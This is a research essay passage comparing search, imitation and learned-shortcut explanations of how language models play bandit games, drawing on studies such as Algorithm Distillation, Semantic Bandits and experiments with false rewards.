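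The model's choices should also depend on who is described as acting. People treat the results of their own gambles differently from results they only watch, and a good predictor of text about people would reproduce that difference.

The record of past choices is evidence about the character, and this could produce suffix failures. Suppose the text at first fits equally well with a curious player, who repeats the last button half the time, and a stubborn one, who repeats it 90% of the time. The chance of a repeat is then 70%. After six repeats in a row, the odds favor the stubborn player by 0.9⁶ to 0.5⁶, or about 34 to 1, and the chance of another repeat rises to 89%. A run that began by accident can therefore make further repeats more likely. GPT-4's long runs on one button fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that copies whatever appears most often in the record.

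In most of the bandit studies, however, the model had been post-trained. According to the persona selection model, the agent choosing the arms is then the Assistant, a helpful and knowledgeable character who has no reason to neglect an arm. The theory therefore has to attribute most of the failures to the network's limits rather than to the character. Marks and colleagues explain some strange errors this way. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then took the answer back. They suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. Gemma 2 similarly calculated that one arm was best and chose another. The explanation is plausible, but because the theory can attribute any error to either the character or the network's limits, errors can rarely show it to be wrong.

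### Learning from one's own choices and from someone else's

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, found that a language model's behavior depends on who is described as acting. They had Anthropic's Claude 1.2 play slot machines at temperature 0. Each prompt described casinos with two machines apiece, listed past winnings and asked which machine to play next. In the first experiment, which they ran 50 times, a win paid 50 cents, each machine won with probability 0.25 or 0.75, and the model made 96 visits across four casinos.

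To see how the model learned, they fitted a simple rule to its choices. The rule keeps a value V for each machine and, after a reward r, replaces it with

V becomes V + α₊ × (r − V) if r is above V, or V + α₋ × (r − V) if r is below V.

The best-fitting rates averaged 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. Suppose a machine's value starts at 0.25 and it pays 0.50. With these rates, the value jumps to 0.465. If the machine then pays nothing, the value falls only to about 0.43, and it takes eight losses in a row to bring it below 0.25. A player who learns like this can easily stay with a bad machine after one early win.

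Schubert and colleagues found the same bias in all seven other models they tested. Two of these were base versions of Llama 2, so post-training is not the only source of the bias, although it increased the bias in the Llama 2 models.

When the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid, the bias reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from worse-than-expected payoffs than from better-than-expected ones. In both cases, the model learned more from outcomes that confirmed its choice.

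In the last experiment, another player made half of the visits in some casinos. The record said that "someone else played" a machine and gave the result. Claude 1.2 used this information, since its final regret was 0.02 in these casinos and 0.07 in the others. For its own choices, the learning rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate explained its behavior better than two, so the bias had apparently disappeared.

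People show all three patterns in matching experiments, though their bias toward good surprises is weaker. We would therefore expect this result from a model that imitates human gamblers.

However, the conditions differed in more than who was playing. The other player used both machines equally often, while the model could favor one, and the prompt said that the other player's points would not count toward the model's total. The fitted rates may also be misleading. A player that simply tends to repeat its own choices would appear to ignore its losses, and this apparent bias would disappear for someone else's choices because the habit applies only to its own. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a process other than biased learning could produce the pattern, but say that no experiment with people has yet supported the alternatives.

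They also suggest that the bias may instead be a good way to learn. To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train small transformers from scratch on thousands of two-machine problems. These networks had never seen human text, and a pair of digits in their input marked the choices that were not their own. The networks earned more than both Claude and the human players, and they showed the same three patterns. Earlier simulations suggest why the bias might help. When rewards are rare, learning more from wins widens the gap between the machines' estimated values and makes a switch to the worse machine less likely. When rewards are common, the opposite bias works better.

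The small networks show that the pattern can arise without imitation, but they learned it from reward on these same problems, and the base versions of Llama 2 had no such training. People may have the bias because it is useful, and a text predictor may have it because it imitates what people write. A game in which the bias lowers the score could help to separate the explanations, since a good learner would lose the bias while an imitator would keep it. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether models show the bias in such games.

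### Small changes in wording

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that differ by a few words. Both ask the model to maximize total reward, one "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" and the other "by finding out which arm has" the highest probability. The paper tests GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandit problems with three and five arms. With the first wording, the models often settled early on a poor arm. They explored better with the second, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret. In games with two arms, GPT-4 with its best prompt was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' success probabilities differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

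Instruction-following explains the models' behavior more simply than imitation of a player does. The instruction was to pull the best arm in the first prompt and to find it in the second, and neither prompt describes the player. The first wording could still suggest a player who already knows the best arm, and the second a player who is investigating. The experiment shows that GPT-4 had some ability to explore that the first prompt did not bring out, but we would expect this under either explanation.

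Asking a model to explore doesn't always help, either. In preliminary trials, Sasso and colleagues found no improvement from encouraging "an efficient exploration approach". In the button experiments, a hint to explore did not reduce GPT-4's suffix failures when it was the only addition to the basic prompt. These prompts may have given the models a better explorer to imitate, but that was not enough to improve the results.

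Sasso and colleagues also had the models look for a hidden reward on a grid of 25 squares. Asking for a short plan before each move raised GPT-4's score from 70% to 84% and Gemini 1.5's from 68% to 86%, but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to 27%. The same words can help one model and harm another, so it is risky to attribute the effect of a prompt's wording to the character it suggests.

Schubert and colleagues report that their gambling story was crucial for getting Claude 1.2 to play above chance on all their tasks. They used the story because it let them state the possible rewards and explain that the machines paid at random, so it may have helped by giving the model this information rather than by getting it to imitate a gambler.

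### Whether a simulated optimizer is an optimizer

A network that imitates an agent may do so by searching. An author who writes out a character's winning chess moves has to find those moves somehow. Similarly, a network that predicts a skilled agent in a new situation has no record of what the agent did next, so it has to work out a good action, and searching is one way to do that. For example, Laskin and colleagues trained a network purely to imitate reinforcement learning agents, yet it learned new tasks from its context, with less experience than the original agents needed.

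Defenders of the simulator view can reply that the goal still belongs to the character, because the network pursues it only while it is continuing text about that character and would pursue the opposite goal as readily in the next scene. The comparison with physics makes this reply look stronger than it is. An animal's goal exists in its brain and not in the laws of physics, so governing the animal doesn't make those laws optimizers. In a language model, the activations that represent a character's goal are part of the running network, and so is any comparison of actions that uses them. The 2019 definition requires only that the network contain both the represented goal and the comparison, regardless of whose goal it is or how long it lasts.

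A simulated character is a real optimizer if the network simulates it by searching. If the network instead predicts the character's choices from learned habits, the character may look like an optimizer in the text while nothing in the network optimizes. Imitation can explain why a model acts as if it had a goal, but not how it picks its actions. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters. They say the distinction between pretending to act for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot" once the actions have real effects.

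### The chess master

Suppose the prompt records a game between two grandmasters, up to a position that has never occurred before. If the model reliably continues with strong moves, it can't be recalling them, so the network must contain either some form of look-ahead or very good learned judgment. Leela's network shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead in chess, though it learned this from chess rather than general text.

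The model predicts moves for White and Black in turn, so the goal reverses with every move, as we would expect on the simulator view. The reversals show that neither player's goal is fixed in the weights, because a network with a fixed goal of White winning would start to choose bad moves for Black. They are still compatible with a full search on every move, since an ordinary chess program also searches for the best moves for both sides.

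If the prompt describes White as a beginner, the model should choose worse moves. It might do this with a cruder process, or it might find the good move and then predict that a beginner would miss it. In the second case the model still searches, but it uses the result only as an input to its prediction, so its playing strength alone would understate what it computes.

Chess also shows that a network can acquire goal-directed behavior without imitation. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy. They also cite small language models that seem to have acquired new abilities when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles. A language model with enough training of this kind might play the same moves as a chess master without predicting what a master would play.

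### The bandit expert

Suppose the prompt describes an expert on bandit problems with 88 rounds left to play. Training text contains many chess games written out move by move, but probably few long records of experts pressing buttons. It contains many more explanations of what such an expert should do, so a model that imitates it should be better at explaining the right strategy than at carrying it out, as Gemma 2 was. Fine-tuning on games played by UCB greatly helped the smallest Gemma 2 model, so it learned something from examples of expert play that it had not learned from explanations.

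The plain prompting loop also fails to preserve the player's plans. A human expert who presses green may intend to try red next, but the loop records only the press. In the next round, the model has to infer the plan again and may continue as a player with a different one. The twenty questions game has the same problem, because the chatbot has no chosen object to remember. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily solve it. In the button game, the equivalent would be keeping the model's written plans in the prompt from one round to the next.

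If the model imitates an expert by writing out each button's average, comparing the buttons and following the result, its imitation consists of a written search for reward. Both explanations are then true, and imitation is no reason to reject P2 or P3. The goal still comes from the prompt, and a prompt about a player who wants to lose should reverse it.

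## The explanation by shortcuts learned in training

A network that continues text about an expert may have learned only which button experts tend to press after different kinds of records. A model could also play well by following such rules without imitating anyone, since training strengthens whatever produces good outputs, and a simple rule that is usually right can be enough. If rules like this explain good play in the button game, P3 is false.

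### Amortized heuristics and search

An amortized heuristic picks an action without comparing the options, and its name refers to cost. Training is expensive, but developers pay for it once and spread the expense over every later decision. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by a writer who goes by Beren, contrasts this with direct optimization, which works out an answer to each new problem as it comes up. In a situation x, a direct optimizer chooses

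the action a that maximizes score(a, x).

An amortized optimizer chooses

f(x; θ*), where θ* = the θ that minimizes the average error of f(x; θ) over the training examples.

The first formula maximizes over actions at every decision, while the second minimizes over the network's weights θ only during training. A trained network that had learned to do this maximization over actions would be a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, or very nearly. In the essay's terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training a function like f sometimes produces a direct optimizer inside it.

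A heuristic requires less computation per decision than looking ahead. In the five-button game, a player who looks ahead over ten rounds faces 10¹⁰ possible sequences of presses and rewards. Keeping only a tally of wins and losses for each button greatly reduces the work, but ten rounds can still end in 92,378 different tallies. A heuristic takes one pass through the network, regardless of how many rounds remain.

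Direct and amortized optimizers also respond differently when the task changes. A direct optimizer given a new score can choose well on its next move. A model that has learned to repeat whichever button was just rewarded will keep doing so when told to lose, unless its training also covered that instruction. This difference is why experimenters flip the reward. The essay makes a similar point about chess, where a search program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized player needs millions of example games.

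A model's errors can also help show whether it is searching or using a heuristic. A search fails when it runs out of time or scores options wrongly, and more time fixes the first problem. A heuristic fails when the situation differs from the training examples in a way that matters, and more time doesn't help. We expect a heuristic's mistakes to follow features that were useful in training but are irrelevant to the current task.

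Many systems combine learned shortcuts with search. Beren cites AlphaGo, the Go program, in which a learned function suggests promising moves and a search chooses among them. People seem to act from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and to plan when a problem is new and important. Beren judged that a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and cannot branch. Some readers replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires, and later evidence of look-ahead in Leela's chess network supports their objection.

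### Why the line is one of degree

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the essay, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. Very small games show why. With two buttons and four rounds, only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 different records can precede a choice, so a table with 85 entries can reproduce a player who looks ahead perfectly. No test of behavior within that game could distinguish the table from the player.

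For the full button game, we would need rules instead of a table. We could start with "repeat a button that just gave a reward, otherwise move on", then add exceptions for a button that has failed three times out of four, for an untried button, and for the last few rounds. After enough exceptions, the rules would differ from UCB only in records that hardly ever occur. An experimenter who tested a few hundred records might find no difference.

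Chess shows how well training can substitute for an explicit search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on 10 million games in which Stockfish 16, a leading search program, had evaluated the legal moves. The largest transformer, with 270 million weights and no search program attached, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though it did not copy Stockfish perfectly. Its layers may still look ahead a little, as Leela's do, so the result doesn't rule out search inside the network.

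For any finite set of results, someone can write rules that would have produced them. The explanation by shortcuts is therefore informative only if it specifies a rule that accounts for the same behavior and is simpler than the search it replaces. Researchers have proposed such rules for two well-known experiments.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on the records of other agents as they learned. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything each agent saw, did and received, from its clumsy beginnings to its final skill. They then trained the transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of this history. The training loss is

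−Σ log P(aₜ | history before t, current observation),

which is small when the network gives a high probability to the action that the agent really took. Finally, they froze the weights and let the network act in new tasks, starting with an empty context that filled up with its own actions and rewards.

The stretches of history span several episodes, and the agents get better from one episode to the next. To predict an agent's next action accurately, the network has to infer how good the agent is and how it will improve next. Although the network was not trained to maximize reward, Laskin and colleagues hoped it would learn a general way of improving, and they describe this as an attempt to "amortise" the original algorithm.

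Their simplest navigation task is Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with a goal on one square. The agent knows its own position but not the goal's. It starts each episode in the center, has 20 steps, and receives 1 point for every step it spends on the goal. The goal stays in the same place from episode to episode. The network improved over successive episodes until it performed as well as a network trained directly on reward for a billion steps.

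It also needed less experience than the agents it had learned from, but much of this gain came from how the researchers prepared the data rather than from a better algorithm. The original algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent at once and pooled what they learned. Each saved history followed only one copy, so it shows faster progress than that copy's own experience would have produced. Another version used a single copy, and the researchers kept only every tenth episode, which makes the recorded agent appear to learn ten times as fast.

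### Going back to where the reward was

Some readers took the result as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. A critic replied online that a much simpler rule would produce the same result. The 81 possible tasks in Dark Room differ only in which square is the goal, so a single rewarded episode in the context is enough to identify the task. The network could return to the square where it last received a reward, and wander roughly at random if the context contains no reward.

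A player following this rule would do very well. The farthest squares are eight steps from the center, so a player who knows where the goal is always has at least 12 of its 20 steps left to collect points by standing still. Finding the goal is harder, because a player can visit at most 20 of the 80 squares around the center in one episode. A blind sweep of the room therefore takes at least four episodes, and more if the player forgets where it has been. The critic allowed that the network had probably learned some extra habits, such as trying a different part of the room after a failure, but he doubted that they amounted to anything worth calling a mesa-optimizer.

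He offered this as a strong suspicion and did not test it on the trained network. The published results are compatible with it, but most are also compatible with the original interpretation. In-context improvement first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and contexts of two to four episodes were enough for nearly optimal play. An algorithm that slowly refined its estimates over hundreds of episodes could not store them in such a short context. But a short context would also be enough for a network that inferred the current policy from recent episodes and output a slightly better one. The network's attention maps show that it uses several earlier episodes, which would be necessary under either explanation.

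Individual runs might be more informative than the main published curves, which average 100 runs. In a single run, a player that returns to the last reward should improve suddenly, on the first episode after it finds the goal, while a gradual learner should improve in small steps. Averaging sudden jumps that happen at different times also produces a gradual curve.

### The comparison with expert demonstrations

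Laskin and colleagues also trained a network on the records of agents that had finished learning, a method they call expert distillation. The architecture and context length were the same, but this network's performance in Dark Room stayed flat or got worse. The comparison shows that a long context is not enough by itself to produce improvement, and that the training data must include agents failing and improving.

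The critic replied that the network would need those failures just as much to learn a shortcut. In the expert records every episode ends in reward, so the network can't learn to act differently after a success than after a failure. He guessed that it picks a goal familiar from training and keeps walking there. Laskin and colleagues similarly say that the network doesn't know how to explore because it has never seen an expert do it. If both accounts are right, the comparison can't show whether the successful network learned a reinforcement learning algorithm or the rule about returning.

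In a related test, the researchers started the context with records of agents at different levels of skill. The network trained on expert play roughly maintained the level it was shown, while the one trained on learning histories improved until its play was almost optimal. It improved faster when the starting record was better, but a better record is also more likely to contain a reward that the network can return to.

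### What transfer would show

The other environments are harder, but the critic thought his objection applied to them as well. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of locations, and the network saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. It still played nearly optimally when tested on combinations that were mostly new, so it can't have been recalling a list of tasks, though it could have been returning to two places instead of one.

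The number of training tasks had a large effect. Networks trained on 18 or fewer combinations showed no improvement in context on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and the best were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Wang and colleagues similarly found that small transformers learned a general method only when their training tasks varied enough. A network trained on 18 tasks can succeed by memorizing 18 routes. When there are too many tasks to memorize, a network may still learn a general shortcut, and varying the goals within one room doesn't rule that out.

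The critic said that if a network trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, he would take it as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer running a reasonably general learning algorithm. The Key-to-Door result doesn't meet this standard because that network was trained on Key-to-Door tasks.

Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment comes closer to testing this explanation. They trained a network on records of the UCB algorithm playing games with ten arms and 100 rounds, in which the reward favored the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time. In the test, the reward favored the even-numbered arms equally often. The network did nearly as well as UCB, while a network trained on expert play and one trained directly on reward both failed. So the first network had not simply learned the easy shortcut of preferring odd-numbered arms.

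How much this counts against the critic depends on how noisy the rewards were. If a good arm gives a reward almost every time, the rule "go back to what was rewarded" carries over easily from odd arms to even ones. If rewards are erratic, that rule does little better than chance, as in the five-button game, and a player who nearly matches UCB must be using more of the record. In both cases, the test is still the same kind of game as in training, where even-numbered arms were sometimes the good ones.

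*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses a 10 by 10 version of the same room to test whether a network generalizes to "unseen" problems. The network is trained on 80 goal positions and tested on the other 20. The new problems differ from the old ones only in where the goal is, so the rule about returning could again explain success on them.

### Buttons with meaningful names

In Algorithm Distillation, the candidate shortcut comes from the training tasks. A general-purpose language model could learn shortcuts from ordinary text, where an option with an attractive name is usually better than one with an ugly name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested for this by changing the names of the arms while keeping the rewards the same.

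Their main game has three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25 points, and a run lasts ten turns. The prompt lists how often the model has tried each arm and the average reward so far. In one condition, the arms' names are random strings such as "f4tjo5". In others they are ranks ("Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward", "Lowest Reward"), adjectives such as "excellent" and "awful", or descriptions that a knowledgeable reader could rank, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". The meaningful names are either accurate or misleading, with the best and worst swapped. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten runs in each condition.

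Regret is reported as a share of the maximum. A player who picks the worst arm ten times loses 10 × 50 = 500 points compared with the best arm, and has a regret of 1. A player who picks at random has an average regret of 0.5, and UCB1, a standard version of UCB, has a regret of 0.15. The table gives results for the plain bandit setting, in which the prompt describes the task as a bandit problem.

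| Names of the arms | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Accurate ranks | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Swapped ranks | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Swapped ranks, with a warning about names | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Swapped ranks, with the warning and an instruction to explore | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Swapped ranks, all rewards negative | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

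With random strings, Qwen and Gemini essentially match UCB1. That sounds impressive until one works out what UCB1 does here. The arms pay exactly the same amount every time, so a player who tries each arm once knows everything. The three trials cost 0, 25 and 50 points, and choosing the best arm for the other seven turns costs nothing, so the regret is

(0 + 25 + 50) / 500 = 75 / 500 = 0.15.

The exploration bonus has almost no effect on which arm UCB1 picks. In a game of ten rounds, an arm tried once gets a bonus of only about 2 points, while the arms are 25 points apart, so UCB1 never returns to a worse arm. A model can get the same score by picking any arm with a count of zero and otherwise copying the name next to the largest average. This rule does not weigh uncertainty or look ahead, and the model doesn't need to calculate the averages because the prompt supplies them.

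Qwen did depend on that help. When the prompt gave it the raw list of turns, its regret with random strings rose from 0.16 to 0.23 in the bandit setting and from 0.15 to 0.38 in a setting about planting crops in three fields.

Adding noise did not make the task much harder. Even at the highest noise level, one trial of the best arm gives a higher reward than one trial of the middle arm about 92% of the time.

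The swapped ranks had a large effect on Qwen and OLMo. In a setting about recommending clothes, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst item on every turn of all ten runs. Gemini was less affected, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the same setting when the items had real names and the prompt described the weather. In the plain setting with swapped ranks, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from longer reasoning, since the researchers limited the other two models' reasoning to 150 tokens.

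A rank used as a name also describes the reward, so a model that believes a false rank has arguably read the prompt correctly and been misled. The adjectives are better evidence of a shortcut, but their effect was smaller. With adjectives swapped in the bandit setting, regret was 0.51 for OLMo, 0.29 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemini.

### Negative rewards and warnings

In another condition, the researchers subtracted 100 from every reward, so the arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the differences between the arms or the best strategy for a player with no expectations about the size of rewards. However, the models explored much more. Qwen's regret with swapped ranks fell from 0.79 to 0.17 in the bandit setting and from 0.90 to 0.15 in the clothing setting.

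One experiment separated the sign of a reward from its size by forcing the model's first choice, setting its reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recording whether the model switched on the next turn. Qwen and OLMo switched far more often when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed the effect only with the clothing items. The size of the reward had no consistent influence. A rule of staying after a positive number and switching after a negative one fits these results quite well, and a model could pick up such a rule from text in which positive scores usually mean success.

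Warning the models that the names might be misleading helped, but not reliably. When the ranks were swapped, the warning reduced Qwen's regret to 0.47 in the bandit setting, which was still three times its regret with random strings, and only to 0.78 in the clothing setting. When the prompt also said "Make sure to explore", all three models tried nearly every arm. If the names were accurate, however, the models wasted turns checking names they could have trusted.

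### What trust in names leaves unexplained

A model that searches could also produce much of this pattern if it began with strong beliefs about names. A player who is almost certain that the ranks in the names are accurate would choose "Highest Reward", receive 25 points and conclude that the other arms give even fewer. It would never discover its mistake, because it wouldn't try the other arms and doesn't know what a good reward would be. Its score would be terrible, but it would be choosing the arm with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. The fact that OLMo chose badly every time is therefore no evidence that it doesn't search.

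Trust in names can't explain how OLMo played when the names were random strings. It tried an average of 1.4 of the three arms over ten turns in the farming setting, and 1.2 in the clothing setting. Its regret was 0.47 in both, about what a player would get by picking an arm at random and staying with it. A player with no expectations about names or rewards has an even chance of finding a better arm if it switches on its second turn. Because a better arm would increase its reward on all nine remaining turns and a worse one would reduce it on only one, a player maximizing expected reward should try another arm.

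One could also suppose that OLMo believes rewards are usually near zero. Even 25 points would then seem unusually good, and −25 would be a reason to explore. This would explain why OLMo is reluctant to explore when rewards are positive and more willing when they are negative. But if OLMo were relying on an ordinary belief about size, its behavior should change gradually with the reward, and be almost the same at 0.1 as at −0.1. A sharp change at zero looks more like a rule about the reward's sign.

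The instruction to explore also counts against this defense. It gives no information about which arm is best, and a player maximizing its reward should already explore as much as is worthwhile. Yet when the researchers added it to the warning, OLMo's regret with random strings fell from 0.47 to about 0.16 in the farming setting, whereas the warning alone had made little difference. OLMo was capable of the better policy but did not use it until the prompt included the instruction. This evidence is only suggestive, because OLMo could have taken the instruction as a hint that exploring would increase its reward. The researchers also acknowledge that the exact figures are uncertain, since they did only ten runs per condition.

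One published example of Gemini's written reasoning is even harder to attribute to prior beliefs. Gemini had to recommend a shirt for a cold climate. It had found that a flannel shirt earned 25 points and a T-shirt 50, the reverse of what the weather would suggest, and it had never tried the tank top, which earned 75. A reasoner who learned from this reversal would have had more reason to try the tank top. Gemini called it "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and went back to the flannel shirt, because the flannel shirt's true average might be higher than the record showed.

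This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, but in it Gemini compared all three shirts in writing and gave a reason for its choice. It seems to have learned a low estimate for the tank top in training, and the rewards failed to change that estimate. A shortcut can replace a search or supply the scores the search uses, and in both cases the model would press the wrong button.

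## Tests that can tell the three explanations apart

An internal search, an imitated player and a learned shortcut can all lead a model to press the same button. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one part of the task and see whether the model's choices change. The most direct test is to change only the reward. If a model selects actions for expected reward, as P2 claims, false rewards should lead it to worse actions.

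### Improvement from a bare number

Song and colleagues make the strongest case that models respond to rewards. Their program scores each answer with a number and puts the answer and its score into the next prompt, beside the word "Reward". The model gets no explanation of what was wrong.

In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. It solved 49% when the attempts were independent and a perfect checker picked out any correct one. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticizes its own answers in words, reached 47% and 44%. On simulated science tasks, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine. On problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode improved from 9% to 33%, compared with 23% for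 Reflexion.

Song and colleagues use what they call a "duck test", arguing that a model that behaves as if it is doing reinforcement learning probably is. As evidence, they report that the model's scores rise as the record of attempts in its prompt grows, that it both explores and exploits, and that it does worse when the prompt includes only the last three attempts or leaves out the rewards.

Some of this behavior came from the prompt. In the version that solved 90%, the prompt alternated between asking for a completely different answer and asking for a higher reward, so the program determined when the model explored. GPT-4.1 still solved 84% when it could choose which to do, though the prompt continued to describe both.

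The evidence about missing rewards is also less direct than it sounds. One condition set every reward to 0, which still indicates that every attempt failed. Another showed no rewards and asked only for different answers, so it changed the instruction as well as the reward. Both did worse than the full method, but Song and colleagues show this only in graphs, without giving the numbers. Neither condition gave high scores to bad attempts, which would have been a harder test.

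The scores in Game of 24 are also unusually informative. After each arithmetic step, a separate query to GPT-4.1 rates from 0 to 3 whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, so a 3 is a hint that the step was right. A model that was only trying to solve the puzzle would use this hint as readily as one that was trying to get a high reward.

A test with abstracts avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training, given only their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. It reached 0.59 over 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model could not have remembered the abstracts, so the scores seem to have guided it. However, this measure doesn't penalize extra words, so longer attempts would also score higher. Repeating the test with random scores would show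 how much of the gain came from the rewards.

Song and colleagues also gave earlier pieces of writing random rewards of 1 or 10 and measured how strongly each of 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B attended to them. Attention varied with the reward in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to writing with a high reward and 348 to writing with a low one. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the writing can't explain the difference. The network evidently processes the rewards, but this result doesn't show whether they change what it writes.

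### Improvement with the wrong number

Kwon and colleagues ran the harder test. Their main experiment used Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks, two in programming and one in simulated science. The improvement was almost unchanged when the scores were random, inverted or missing. In the follow-up with six models, every condition used the same five earlier attempts per programming problem, so only the scores differed.

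Of 360 problem-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement over answering without a record. Another 133 improved regardless of the rewards, and 14 were reward-sensitive, meaning that true scores gave a better result than both random and inverted ones.

The figure of 14 probably understates the effect of rewards, because a tie counts as insensitive. If the scores had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would still do best by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. Fourteen is far below that, so ties must have been very common, unless true scores made the answers worse. When the model accumulated its own record, reward-sensitive problems accounted for half of the improvement on one of the programming benchmarks.

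Kwon and colleagues' measurements of copying are more informative. They took a record of ten attempts and calculated

effect of showing an attempt = log P(attempt | full record) − log P(attempt | record without it),

averaged over the attempt's tokens. A positive value means that seeing an old attempt makes the model more likely to write it again. For the worst attempt in the record, the effect was 0.416 with no scores, 0.360 with its true low score and 0.474 with a false high score. The score therefore moved copying in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, but by at most 0.058, which is about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. If we compare the low score directly with the high one, the difference is 0.114, or 27%. By either measure, the model was more likely to repeat a failed attempt after seeing it, even when the prompt marked it as a failure.

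The order of the record mattered more than the scores. A false low score reduced exact copies of the best attempt from 3.0% to 1.6% of answers, while moving that attempt to the end of the record raised them to 13.2%. Without a record, 16.3% of the model's programs happened to match one of the ten attempts, compared with 30.5% when it saw the record with true scores. Scoring every attempt as 0 lowered this only to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%. In the button game, a model that tends to copy the latest attempt would tend to keep pressing the button it had just pressed, regardless of the reward.

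### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. A score for each step of a calculation shows where an attempt went wrong, while the share of tests a program passes does not. Song and colleagues mostly report the best result so far, while Kwon and colleagues mostly report the average quality of the attempts.

The two studies also used different models. Kwon and colleagues' open models have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and none of the models they tested is known to exceed 100 billion. Song and colleagues' method also helped Qwen3-32B, so size can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't test Qwen3-32B with false scores, so its gains may not have depended on the rewards either. Neither study includes the strongest models of 2026.

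The results conflict more directly on the simulated science tasks, because both studies used the same ones. GPT-4.1 mini did worse when all its rewards were 0, while Qwen-3.5-9B did about as well with random rewards as with true ones. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical scores with words such as "failure" and "partial success", inverting them did reduce Qwen's performance, which suggests that the model had trouble interpreting numbers.

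Kwon and colleagues' main comparison also does not rule out a modest effect. On one programming benchmark, performance was 0.028 higher with true scores than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098).

These results most plausibly mean that mid-sized models respond weakly to rewards, and that rewards help more when they give specific information about the attempt. Song and colleagues' results therefore don't establish P2, and Kwon and colleagues' results don't refute it outside the tasks and models they tested. Rerunning Game of 24 with GPT-4.1 and inverted step scores would be an easy way to narrow the disagreement.

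Even if a model responded strongly to rewards, we could not tell which explanation is right. A model imitating a gambler would respond to rewards, and so would one that repeats whatever was just rewarded.

### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter also has to change other parts of the game to tell the explanations apart. The table below assumes a model that already plays well with neutral names and a full record. "Search" means comparing the arms by the objective in the prompt. "Imitation" means predicting what a competent player in the text would do. "Shortcut" means a rule such as "repeat what was rewarded and prefer arms with good names", applied without exceptions for unusual cases.

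| Change to the game | Search | Imitation | Shortcut | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the rewards of the best and worst arms | Follows the new rewards | Follows the new rewards | Follows the new rewards | All three |
| Make every reward negative, with the same gaps between arms | Same choices, once it knows the range of rewards | May change, since people treat losses differently from gains | Switches too often, because nothing looks like a win | Imitation and shortcut, if both change |
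| Give the worst arm an attractive name, despite a long record against it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Keeps returning to it | Search and imitation |
| Describe the player as impatient, with the same instruction to maximize | No change | Explores less | No change | Search and shortcut |
| State that 50 rounds remain instead of one | Explores more, but only if it looks ahead | Explores more | No change | Search and imitation, or search and shortcut |
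| Ask for the lowest total reward | Picks the worst arm | Picks the worst arm | Stays with the rewarded arms | Search and imitation |
| Pay each reward one round late, and say so | Credits the earlier press | Credits the earlier press | Repeats the press listed next to the reward | Search and imitation |

In principle, two changes to the prompt can together separate all three explanations, though no single change can. Asking for the lowest total distinguishes the shortcut from the other two, and describing the player as impatient distinguishes imitation. A model that switches to the worst arm on request and ignores the player's impatience would fit search best.

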